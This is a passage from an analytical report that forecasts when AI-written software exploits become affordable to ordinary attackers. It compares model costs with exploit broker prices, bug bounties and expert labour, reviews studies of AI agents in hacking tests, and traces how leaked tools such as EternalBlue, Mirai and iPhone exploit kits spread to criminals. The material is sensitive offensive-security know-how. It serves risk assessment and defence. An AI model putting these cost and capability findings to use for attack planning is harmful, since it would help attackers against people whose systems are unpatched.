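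Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that if an ability will eventually spread whatever the leading developers do, the time between its first appearance and its general availability is mainly useful for adapting. AISI likewise treats the delay as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

Defenders' adaptation complicates the forecast, because targets change between the closed model's first success and the open-weight model's release. Defenders in Project Glasswing had almost five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Attackers can't use a vulnerability found and fixed in that time against an updated browser, but they can still use one against an office server that nobody has updated.

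## Comparing the cost with market prices for exploits

People were buying and selling exploits long before AI could write them, so market prices can be used to check the costs measured so far. If many people could produce an exploit for $1,000, nobody would keep paying $100,000 for it. The comparison is easy to get wrong because buyers use the word "exploit" for several products, and most published prices are advertisements rather than records of sales.

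### Who buys exploits

Software makers pay for reports of flaws in their products so they can fix them. They publish a scale of rewards, known as a bug bounty, and the finder must disclose the flaw to collect. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that defensive buyers weigh a flaw against the cost of redesigning the software to eliminate its whole class of flaws.

9to5Mac explains that brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, usually to governments or their contractors. Brokers base their offers to researchers on what those customers will pay. Ellis cites two former brokers who took commissions of 15% to 17%.

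Governments pay for what an exploit lets them do, and two agencies can value the same exploit very differently. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a list of about 150 prices compiled by AI research agents, includes a Linux zero-day that the researcher Charlie Miller sold in 2007. Miller's costs were the same whoever bought it, but one American agency offered $10,000 and another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. The second agency eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

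Criminals such as ransomware groups can also break into a network with a stolen password or an N-day, so the price of the cheapest substitute limits what they will pay for an exploit. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's firewall software, and a zero-day for an internet-connected device cost about $1,000. Some ordinary attackers could therefore afford a zero-day before AI could write one. For such targets, autonomous exploitation matters only once it costs less than buying an exploit.

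### Price lists by target

The table gives the highest advertised prices. Zerodium, an American broker, was the first to publish its prices, and Crowdfense is a broker in Dubai. Zerodium's figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. Crowdfense's come from 9to5Mac, Cyber Security News and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The two bounties come from Ellis and Dolan-Gavitt. A dash means these sources give no comparable price.

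| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 | Software maker's bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million to $7 million | $2 million (Apple, 2025) |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million | – |
| Phone, attacked by text message with no action by its owner | – | – | $9 million | – |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | – | $1.5 million | $3 million to $5 million | – |
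| Chrome | $80,000 | $500,000 | $2 million to $3 million | $250,000 (Google, 2026) |
| Safari | $80,000 | – | $2.5 million to $3.5 million | – |
| Website publishing software | – | $100,000 | – | – |

The products in each row are similar but not identical. For example, Crowdfense's Chrome price is for an exploit that gains extra privileges on the computer as well as running the attacker's code.

Operation Zero, a Russian broker, is missing because accounts of its prices conflict. In September 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain. According to the compiled list, its founder cut the figure to $2.5 million in August 2025, but Ellis writes that the $20 million offer stood through 2025.

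Brokers usually pay less than they advertise, historically 30% to 70% of their published maximum. One of the few confirmed sales comes from a criminal case. Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero* reports that Peter Williams, who worked for an American exploit developer, stole eight zero-day exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for about $1.3 million, an average of about $162,500 each.

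The compiled list compares that average with the $20 million offer and puts the advertised price at 124 times the real one. But it doesn't show that the eight exploits were full phone chains, and Williams could accept a low price because he had paid nothing to develop them.

### Four products with one name

Ellis, drawing on talks and interviews by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, distinguishes four things that people buy. One is a defect, such as the missing check for malformed pictures in Folio, the imaginary document reader. Most defects never become part of an attack. The security company Xint reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that in September 2026 a commercially available AI model found a critical defect in Chrome's V8 component for $4.24.

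A partial exploit turns a defect into a useful ability, such as using a picture to overwrite a chosen part of Folio's memory, but leaves the thief stuck in the sandbox. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense prices partial chains case by case, in proportion to full ones. An exploit that Anthropic described early in 2026 was partial because it worked only in a test environment without some of a browser's normal protections.

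The highest prices in the table are for a full chain, which takes the thief from an opened document to control of the computer. Lasting access is the ability to keep reading the office's files for months, even when updates to Folio break the original exploit. A buyer of lasting access may not care whether the seller uses an exploit at all. The Chinese contractor i-Soon, for instance, charged per email inbox.

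Comparing the cost of one product with the price of a different one suggests bargains that don't exist. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists a Chrome flaw's $55,000 bounty beside the $4.39 spent running the model on it, but the model only had to trigger a crash from a flaw that somebody else had already found.

### What else the buyer pays for

Buyers also pay for reliability. Maor Shwartz, one of the former brokers, said his customers made a first payment after a test period of about two weeks and paid the rest over three to six months. Instalments limit the buyer's loss if the exploit proves unreliable or the software's maker fixes the flaw.

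Exclusivity can double an exploit's price. The seller of the Fortinet exploit asked about $60,000 for a sale to one buyer and half that for a shared copy. But even expensive exploits are not always exclusive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used since November 2025.

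Secrecy matters because a victim who notices an attack may capture the exploit, identify the attacker and alert the software's maker. Somebody also has to repair the exploit whenever an update breaks it. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. At that rate, upkeep would exceed the purchase price after 35 months.

A simple formula shows how these things affect the most a buyer should pay:

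> Highest worthwhile price = (w − m)/q

Here *w* is what the exploit is worth to the buyer each month, *m* is the monthly maintenance cost, and *q* is the chance that it permanently stops working in any month. Suppose an exploit is worth $500,000 a month and costs $200,000 a month to maintain. If *q* is 5%, the exploit lasts 20 months on average, and the buyer should pay at most $6 million for it. If *q* rises to 20%, it lasts five months on average and the maximum price falls to $1.5 million, although the exploit costs just as much to develop.

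d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that AI is already having this effect. A "half-day" is a zero-day in software that AI models search so intensively that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. Her firm, Margin Research, works in this market, and her argument rests on its logic more than on recorded sales. If she is right, prices could fall because defenders have AI, before ordinary attackers can afford to use it.

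### Where a ratio of 50,000 comes from

Live in the Future's *Zero-Day Exploits Used to Cost $2.5 Million. AI Finds Them for $50* makes the most dramatic comparison. It divides Zerodium's $2.5 million price for an Android exploit chain by the $50 it supposedly cost to find an old OpenBSD flaw with Mythos Preview, and reports a 50,000-fold fall in cost.

The $50 figure excludes the failed runs. Including them brings the cost of the search to almost $20,000 and reduces the ratio to 125. The $2.5 million is an advertised maximum from 2019. If a broker paid 30% to 70% of it, the ratio would be between 38 and 88. Crowdfense's newer offer of $5 million, if paid in full, would raise the ratio to 250.

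These ratios are meaningless because they compare different products. Anthropic paid to find a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs mostly on servers. Zerodium wanted a full Android exploit chain that takes over a phone without any action by its owner and survives a restart. A buyer of Android chains would pay nothing for the OpenBSD flaw.

The article makes one attempt to allow for failures. It divides $50 by 17.5%, the share of ExploitGym's targets that Mythos Preview exploited, and gets $285 per exploit. That would bring its own ratio below 9,000, but the correction doesn't work either, because the success rate comes from known flaws in other programs and doesn't measure how often a search of OpenBSD succeeds.

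### Chrome, like for like

XBOW's Chrome exploit of August 2026 allows a better comparison because both the sale price and the seller's cost are public for the same exploit chain. Google paid XBOW $250,000. XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, said the computing cost about $40,000 and one researcher worked alongside the agents for six days, according to 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's press release. Assuming the researcher's time is worth $2,000 a day, the total cost was $52,000, about a fifth of Google's reward.

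Crowdfense advertises $2 million to $3 million for a Chrome chain. Sellers usually receive 30% to 70% of the advertised price, which would be $600,000 to $2.1 million, or roughly 12 to 40 times XBOW's cost. But XBOW's chain is not quite what Crowdfense wants, because a broker's customer expects exclusive use and XBOW told Google about all three flaws. The customer may also want extra privileges on the computer and repairs to the chain after each update. A broker would also want proof that the chain works reliably on the version of Chrome most people use, and XBOW demonstrated it on the Beta version.

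The cost evidence is also incomplete. The $40,000 is a vendor's round figure for one success. It probably excludes the development of XBOW's platform and may exclude an earlier submission to Google that took two months. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Epoch AI's researchers spent more than twice as much trying to exploit Chrome with an open-weight model and no human help, without success.

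Still, a small criminal group with a skilled member and access to a comparable model could afford $40,000. If the computing cost falls four- or fivefold a year, it will drop to a lone professional's limit of $10,000 by the summer of 2027. An ordinary attacker would still have to replace the researcher's contribution, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

The margin between cost and price is narrower for a less valuable exploit. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for an exploit against V8. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* describes a V8 exploit that cost about $6,283, including about 20 hours of a security researcher's help. Even these two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researcher's target was a copy of Chrome nine versions out of date.

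### What a forecaster can learn from a price

An advertised price is the most that a buyer is willing to pay. The price of a completed sale also gives a rough upper limit on the seller's cost, because sellers who regularly spent more than they received would go out of business. Neither price measures the cost of production, because prices fall towards cost only when enough sellers compete. If only ten teams in the world can build a phone exploit chain and AI cuts their costs by 90%, they can all go on charging millions.

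High prices are therefore weak evidence that exploits are still expensive to produce. Vlcek gives them more weight in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, arguing that if AI had made finding flaws a commodity, new supply would have pushed prices down, yet the top offers have risen to between $7 million and $9 million. Those offers date from 2024, before any of the models discussed here existed, so they can't show how these models affected prices. Vlcek's company also sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers think discovery is still scarce.

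Vlcek's argument is stronger for exclusive discoveries. Flaws that everybody can find by asking the same public model soon lose their value, but a flaw that only one team can find may become worth more. He accepts that exploits for known flaws have lost most of their value. This fits the results in Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), where GLM-5.3 produced exploits for patched flaws at a median cost of $25.42.

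Falling prices, shorter periods of exclusivity, and bounty programmes that close because they receive too many valid reports are better evidence of cheap supply, but each can have other causes. Zerodium's changes in September 2019 show that prices can easily move without AI. It raised its Android price above its iPhone price, which CERT-EU (2019) attributed to improvements in Android's security. On the same day, according to Ellis, it cut its price for an iPhone exploit that needs one click from the victim from $1.5 million to $1 million. Paganini (2019) quotes the company's explanation, "in accordance with market trends", while Ellis blames an oversupply of such exploits.

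### Prices since April 2026

Google introduced the $250,000 prize for a full Chrome exploit chain in April, cut other Chrome rewards in May, and partly reversed those cuts on 13 October. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that the base reward for a memory-corruption flaw rose from $500 to $2,000, with up to $20,000 for the most serious reports. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, notes that the new scale favours complex flaws.

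The low rewards for simple defects and the high reward for a full chain are what we would expect if AI had made defects cheap to find but chains were still scarce. The October increase fits this explanation less well, though a company might raise rewards because it had cut them so far that good researchers stopped reporting. Google can also change its rewards for reasons unrelated to supply, such as a new budget.

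In early October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty programme. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, many of the automated reports were invalid, and Google had complained in March about flaws that AI had made up. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) adds that Google's staff could not keep up. The pause shows that reports have become cheap to produce and that people who can check them are scarce, but not that valid flaws have become cheap to find. To test that, a forecaster would need to know how many reports Google confirmed before and after the surge in automated reports.

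Criminal markets provide hints about the cost of finding exploits but no price trend. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that 32% were for Microsoft products and 15% for the website software WordPress, mostly its plugins. One seller offered five flaws in a single plugin, and another offered seven in a group of add-ons. Such bundles would make sense if plugin flaws had become easy to find. Some deals closed in under six hours, which could mean plentiful supply or eager buyers. The sellers' claims are unverified, and without comparable figures for earlier years, it is unclear whether any of this is new.

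Political events could hide AI's effect on broker prices. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes the sanctions the United States imposed on Operation Zero on 24 February 2026. Losing a rich buyer could push prices down, while sellers who still deal with Operation Zero may charge more for the risk. Government demand and better defences can also raise prices even as exploits get cheaper to make. Ellis writes that a modern phone exploit chain needs five or more components, up from three about five years ago. Forecasters would therefore get better evidence from prices that fall for several targets and several kinds of buyer at once than from a single broker's list, which can change for many reasons.

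Google's $250,000 prize may be the most useful price to watch. Anyone who can build a Chrome chain for $52,000 could legally make almost $200,000, so if many teams had the ability, several should soon claim the money. XBOW's award, announced in mid-October, was the first in the six months since the rules took effect. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws from Calif, another AI-assisted team, that took three months of part-time work and earned $117,000. Two such teams in half a year suggest that the ability was still rare in 2026, although Google's checks delay the announcements and criminals don't apply for bounties. If ten teams claimed the full prize in the first half of 2027, or Google reduced it because too many qualified, that would be strong evidence that Chrome chains had become cheap.

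## Comparing the cost with human labour

A criminal group that needs an exploit doesn't have to buy one from a broker. It can pay somebody to write it, and if that costs less than running an AI agent, cheap tokens change little. To compare the two, we can express a human-made exploit as a labour cost:

> Labour cost per exploit = w × (H + k × A)

Here *w* is the hourly cost of an expert, *H* is the number of hours a successful exploit takes, *k* is the number of failed projects per success, and *A* is the number of hours the expert spends on a failed project before giving up.

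### Three weeks of expert work

The usual source for *H* is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. It covers 207 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, using data from a private group, which it calls Busby, that found flaws and wrote exploits for them. Busby finished more than 70% of its exploits within 31 days of finding the flaw, and the median was 22 days.

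The study recorded only dates, so working hours have to be estimated. One person working 40 hours a week would put in about 126 hours over 22 days, but a developer may have had other projects or help from a colleague. Busby also didn't exploit every flaw it found, so *k* is probably above zero, though its value is a guess. If there is one failed attempt for each success, and it is abandoned after 40 hours, an exploit takes 166 hours. At $60 an hour, that comes to $9,960, almost exactly the most a lone professional can spend on one operation.

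The closest AI comparison is Mythos Preview's set of Windows exploits, which cost about $1,960 each. Microsoft products accounted for 55 of Busby's 207 flaws, and many of Busby's exploits, like Mythos Preview's, worked only for someone who already had access to the machine. On these figures, the model costs about a fifth as much as the expert.

The gap may be wider today because software has become harder to exploit since Busby's time. Ellis describes phone exploit chains getting longer, which suggests this. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. A forecaster can use 126 hours for an ordinary desktop program from ten years ago, but should expect a current phone or browser to take much longer.

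### What an hour costs

Most pay figures are for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems with permission. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) gives average American pay of $53.09 an hour and says that testing firms charge customers $100 to $300. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives a later figure of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. Exploit developers are scarcer than testers and probably cost more.

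Pay can also be far lower. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid people in China about $150 for eight hours of testing, or $19 an hour. At that rate, Busby's 126 hours would cost about $2,400, only slightly more than a Windows exploit from Mythos Preview. Where skilled people will work for so little, AI is only slightly cheaper for this kind of work.

None of these figures is a criminal's wage. According to Ellis, the American indictment of the Chinese contractor i-Soon records that customers paid $10,000 to $75,000 for each hacked email account. The hackers may have earned only a small part of that. A forecaster can use $19 and $60 as low and middle assumptions for criminal pay and check whether the conclusion changes.

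Attackers who write their own exploits pay no wage, but they are limited by time. Three weeks of full-time work is more than the "several days" in RAND's description of a hobbyist.

### A three-hour task

Shorter tasks allow a more direct comparison because researchers have timed professionals on them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that people take 2.4 to 4.6 hours to reproduce known flaws in real software. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, using up to 2 million tokens.

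At $60 an hour, the expert costs $180. An attempt by the model costs at most $50, assuming it uses all 2 million tokens and every token is billed at the output price, which Forescout lists as $25 per million for Opus 4.6. Half of all attempts fail, so a success costs at most $100 on average.

The same calculation with the open-weight GLM-5.3, at $4.40 per million tokens, gives $8.80 per attempt. Lyptus's study came out before GLM-5.3, but CAISI rated the model's predecessor equal to Opus 4.6, so a 50% success rate is a cautious assumption. If a more realistic 95% of the tokens are input, and the provider gives no discounts, an attempt costs $3.10.

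| Who does the task | Cost of one attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Testing firm, $100 to $300 an hour | $300 to $900 | $300 to $900, if the expert never fails |
| Salaried tester, $60 an hour | $180 | $180, if the expert never fails |
| Opus 4.6, all tokens at the output price | $50 | $100 |
| GLM-5.3, all tokens at the output price | $8.80 | $17.60 |
| GLM-5.3, 95% input tokens | $3.10 | $6.20 |

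Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and newer models may cost more. But at a 50% success rate, a model is cheaper than the $60 tester as long as its average price stays below $45 per million tokens. At $19 an hour, the expert costs only $57, which is still more than GLM-5.3 but may be less than Opus 4.6.

Ellis cites CVE-Genie, a system that offers a rough check on the costs in the table. It reproduced 51% of a set of recent known flaws for $2.77 each. If $2.77 was the cost per attempt rather than per success, each success still cost less than $5.50, which is close to the table's lowest figure.

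Other comparisons give very different ratios. *PentestChain* (Dunsin, 2026) repeats an estimate that a GPT-4 agent was about 2.8 times cheaper than human labour in 2024. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent's work on 54 hacking-competition puzzles cost $109, against $17,218 for human experts, a 156-fold difference. The human figure assumes about 6.6 hours of work per puzzle. The ratio depends on those hours as much as on the price of tokens, and experts are not normally paid to solve such puzzles. The three-hour comparison suggests a smaller advantage, from less than twofold to about thirtyfold.

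### When the attacker has no skill

Comparing costs assumes that the attacker could otherwise hire an expert or do the work themselves. Many hobbyists can do neither, so whether an agent can replace the skill they lack matters more to them than whether it costs less than human labour.

In 2025 the answer was mostly no. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The challenges included three complete multi-step attacks.

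On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. AI helped mainly at the start, by giving novices some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to continue. AI refusals also hindered half of the people with access.

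RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours allowed to people with a chatbot in the earlier trial. Model charges for all the challenges totalled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process hung.

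The later study used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, though an attacker gets both. A bigger limitation is that RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. They tried to write prompts that a novice could write, but they did not test whether novices could install the tool, notice a hung process and decide what to do about it.

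The targets also had no defenders. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so an attacker starting on a fresh system might pay more. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Their results support this for undefended machines with known flaws, but not for an updated browser.

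Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that did not. Elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. The groups are so unequal in size that the teams probably chose for themselves whether to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

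Still, both findings have a plausible explanation. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people often limited their AI through poor prompts and gaps in their knowledge, whereas autonomous agents chose their own prompts and tools. A novice can make an agent perform worse by directing it, but RAND's agents needed almost no direction. If this explanation is right, the skill an attacker needs will fall abruptly for each kind of target once agents can handle it alone.

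Skill also helps an attacker recognise a false result. Forescout imitated an inexperienced attacker by giving each model one simple prompt asking for serious flaws in OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of Wi-Fi networks. Opus 4.6 found a real flaw in three of five runs and reported a false one in the other two. Four of the five open-weight models reported only false flaws in every run. A novice could waste days on a false report. The open-weight models date from early 2026, and GLM-5.3 might do better.

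### Agents against professional testers

According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), research prototypes could match junior testers by 2025. Lin and colleagues tried a harder comparison on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals spent about ten hours each looking for ways in. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent system, ARTEMIS, under the same conditions and scored each version on its first ten hours.

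The version of ARTEMIS that took second place used several expensive models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. In the study's abstract, this result appears alongside a cost of $18 an hour for "certain" versions, but that figure is for a different version, which beat only half of the professionals. Only 55% of what the $18 version reported was valid.

The cheaper version had the lowest cost per finding. It made six valid findings in ten hours, at about $30 each, while the more expensive version made nine, at about $66 each. The professionals averaged 6.9, which comes to $87 each at $60 an hour. However, some participants confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, so not every finding represents a working exploit.

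Each side also found weaknesses the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical page that ARTEMIS couldn't handle properly. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers wouldn't open its page. The university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so neither side had to avoid detection.

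Yu and colleagues ran the best test so far of what people add. They matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one tester in each pair Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company. Testers with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings and those without it averaged 5.6, although a tester without AI had the highest individual score.

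The researchers also ran the agent once without a human tester. It made 22 findings and scored higher than the average tester with AI, but it never got from the company's outer network to the internal one. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI did, as did three of the 20 without it. An attacker who wants the company's files could find one working route into the internal network more useful than the agent's 22 findings.

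A single run with a cheap model can't establish that agents need people for this. GPT-6 Astra later completed AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. The cheap model's result applies better to a hobbyist renting a similar model than to the most capable agents.

### The work that people still do

Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by the 20 testers with AI, or one every eight and a half minutes per person. In almost half of them, the tester told the agent what to do next. When one agent reported that it had run out of ways to go further, its tester told it to keep looking, and it later reached the internal network. Another tester accepted the same kind of report and stopped.

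ARTEMIS was also weak at choosing where to look. Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint, so it was able to exploit them and had missed them mainly because it didn't recognise what was worth pursuing.

People also check the results. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings that Yu and colleagues' testers reported with AI and, based on the study's totals, about 19% of those reported without it. The error rates are fairly close, but reviewers had 411 reports to read with AI, compared with 139 without it. Software can do some of this checking. In another Forescout experiment, an agent system raised 72 alerts about OpenNDS and dismissed 66 itself. A second agent tested the other six on a running copy and rejected four, and the remaining two were real.

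Repairing stalled runs takes less time, but a run can fail without it. In Forescout's tests, Gemini 3 Pro made small typing errors in its commands, kept trying to fix them and abandoned its original plan. A year earlier, an older Gemini model had completed the same exploit with a researcher guiding it. TechInformed reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found agents failing to recover from simple errors without human help. Agents have since completed some networks alone, which suggests that the best models now need much less help.

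After the first break-in, an attacker still has to find the valuable files, move to other machines and avoid notice. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* explains that human operators spend hours or days on these steps, and that the slowest steps limit the pace of the whole campaign. In Yu and colleagues' study, this stage accounted for 31% of interventions, the largest share of any stage.

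A criminal can skip some of a tester's work but, unlike the tester, has to hide. About a fifth of the interventions restricted or stopped the agent, partly to keep it away from machines that the testers had no permission to attack.

### When computing is no longer the main cost

In Yu and colleagues' study, model charges were about 5% of the testers' pay, or $7.50 against $150 for a day's work. Free tokens would cut the day's total cost by only about 5%, so falling token prices can barely reduce the cost of an attack that needs this much supervision.

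Harder targets will reach the same point later. Of the estimated $52,000 that XBOW's Chrome exploit cost, the researcher's six days account for $12,000, or 23%, and computing for the rest. Suppose computing becomes 4.5 times cheaper every year while the researcher's part stays the same:

> Total after two years = $40,000/4.5² + $12,000 ≈ $2,000 + $12,000 = $14,000

The researcher's time now accounts for 86% of the cost. Free computing would save another $2,000, but the total would still exceed a lone professional's limit of $10,000. Reducing the researcher's work from six days to one would save $10,000.

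A lone professional who can do the researcher's job pays only for the computing, while someone without that skill has to pay the $12,000 or wait for an agent that can do the job alone. For Chrome, a forecaster should therefore project the hours of human help separately from the price of tokens, and expect attackers with the same budget but different skills to be able to afford an attack at different dates. Firefox was different because GLM-5.3 worked alone, so the human share of each attack was already close to zero.

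## Comparing with how earlier attack tools spread

Many criminals who break into computers don't write exploits or hire people who can, but wait until they can get a tool someone else made. Most earlier attack tools also began with a few skilled users, so how those tools spread provides a separate check on the forecast.

Earlier attack tools can serve as a reference class, which is what forecasters call a set of comparable past cases. For each tool, the useful dates are when a restricted group first used it, when it was released or leaked, when criminals first used it, and when criminal use became wide. Use is wide once many criminals without special resources have the tool, or one campaign has reached at least 10,000 machines. The lag is the time from release or leak to wide use.

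### EternalBlue and Mirai

EternalBlue was a Windows exploit that belonged to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw on 14 March 2017, and on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. By 2 May, and perhaps as early as 24 April, criminals were using it to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, WannaCry, a ransomware program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them, used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers.

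Adylkuzz is better evidence than WannaCry of how quickly attackers with modest means use a leaked exploit. Its first attacks came only 10 to 18 days after the leak. WannaCry is the usual example, but the American and British governments blamed North Korea for it, so it shows little about such attackers.

Mirai took over badly secured cameras, video recorders and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. It needed no exploit at first, because it could log in to many devices with factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) dates its appearance to August 2016. Its author published the source code on 30 September. On 21 October, a Mirai attack hit Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites. *Mirai Malware Infections Skyrocket Following Source Code Release* (Colon) reports that the number of infected devices rose from 213,000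 to 493,000 after the release.

The Dyn attack came three weeks after the release, but newcomers may not have been behind it, since Mirai's first operators were already attacking websites in September. A safer date for when newcomers were using the code is 26 November, eight weeks after the release, when a new variant that could also exploit home routers caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had recorded 15,194 attacks and found dozens of variants, run by competing operators.

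### From spies to thieves

Phone exploits are the hardest for an ordinary attacker to obtain, with advertised prices in the millions. Yet thieves acquired two sets of them in 2025 and 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the spread of an iPhone kit whose 23 exploits combine into five full chains. A surveillance company's customer was using the kit in February 2025. Suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians that summer. By the end of the year, about ten months after the February use, a profit-seeking group in China had put it on a large number of fake finance websites.

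Nobody had published Coruna by then. Google's analysts don't know how it changed hands but suspect a market in second-hand exploits. In *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, Smalley (2026) connects the kit to Peter Williams, the executive who sold eight stolen exploits to Operation Zero. She also reports that criminals used the kit to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

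On 18 March 2026, researchers described DarkSword, the newer iPhone exploit chain that surveillance companies and suspected state groups were using. A version leaked onto the internet a week after its discovery, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). A researcher told The Hacker News (2026) that somebody had probably copied it from a website that Russian spies were using to infect visitors.

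The first reported reuse came almost immediately, on 26 March, but it was by another Russian state group, and it is unclear whether any of its attacks worked. Criminal use is harder to date. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that buys online ads and sends people who tap them to pages carrying iPhone exploits. It links the operation to more than 480 advertising domains, the earliest from 12 May, about seven weeks after the leak. The operation also used Coruna and may have started with it.

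Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) counts at least seven unrelated operators by 30 July, four months after the leak. This count is a better sign of wide use than the number of websites. When Censys examined 100 suspicious sites in April, 49 contained none of the known exploit files, and similarities among the rest suggested a single operator working at scale.

Smalley reports that by November, criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the iPhone spyware infections that the security company iVerify detected. This figure doesn't describe iPhones in general, because iVerify sells phone protection and its consumer data come from people who chose to have their phones checked.

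### Tools that spread slowly or hardly at all

Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for security testers, came out in October 2003 and was available to anyone from the start. Records of its early criminal use are poor, but the Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, reportedly borrowed some of its code. The lag between Metasploit's release and its use in large-scale attacks was therefore at most about five years, and may have been much shorter.

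The spread of Cobalt Strike is better documented. It went on sale in 2012 as a tool for testers to imitate an attacker who is already inside a network, and Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) dates its first observed malicious use to 2016. From 2016 to 2018, Proofpoint attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified to spies or well-resourced criminals. From 2019 it attributed only 15% to any known group, which suggests that many smaller attackers had started using the tool, though an unidentified attacker isn't always a small one.

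In March 2020, somebody released a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike 4.0, which worked without a licence. By the last quarter of that year, the tool featured in 66% of ransomware attacks, according to Cisco Talos figures that Recorded Future (2021) repeats. Use was already spreading in 2019, so the crack can't explain all of the growth. The lag was nine months or less counting from the crack, but seven or eight years counting from the tool's first sale.

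Criminals built some tools to rent out. Blackhole, an exploit kit that appeared in 2010, checked each visitor's browser and chose an exploit to match. By 2012 it was among the most common threats on the web.

Ransomware took a similar path. In 2013, the gang behind CryptoLocker kept its program to itself. In May 2015, a service called Tox let anyone generate ransomware for a share of the ransom, and by 2016 a larger service, Cerber, was running many campaigns at once. Newer groups still start with other people's code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Gunra began in April 2025 with ransomware based on code leaked in 2022 from Conti, an older gang. Gunra then wrote its own program, rented it to others, and claimed 32 victims by March 2026.

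Some public exploits barely spread. The leak that contained EternalBlue also included EsteemAudit, which attacked only old versions of Windows and never caused a comparable outbreak. In September 2019, Metasploit's developers released an exploit for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that many experts expected to produce another WannaCry. Criminals tried it about two months later, but it often crashed the target, and no large outbreak followed.

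The table collects the dates. A dash means that no reliable date is available.

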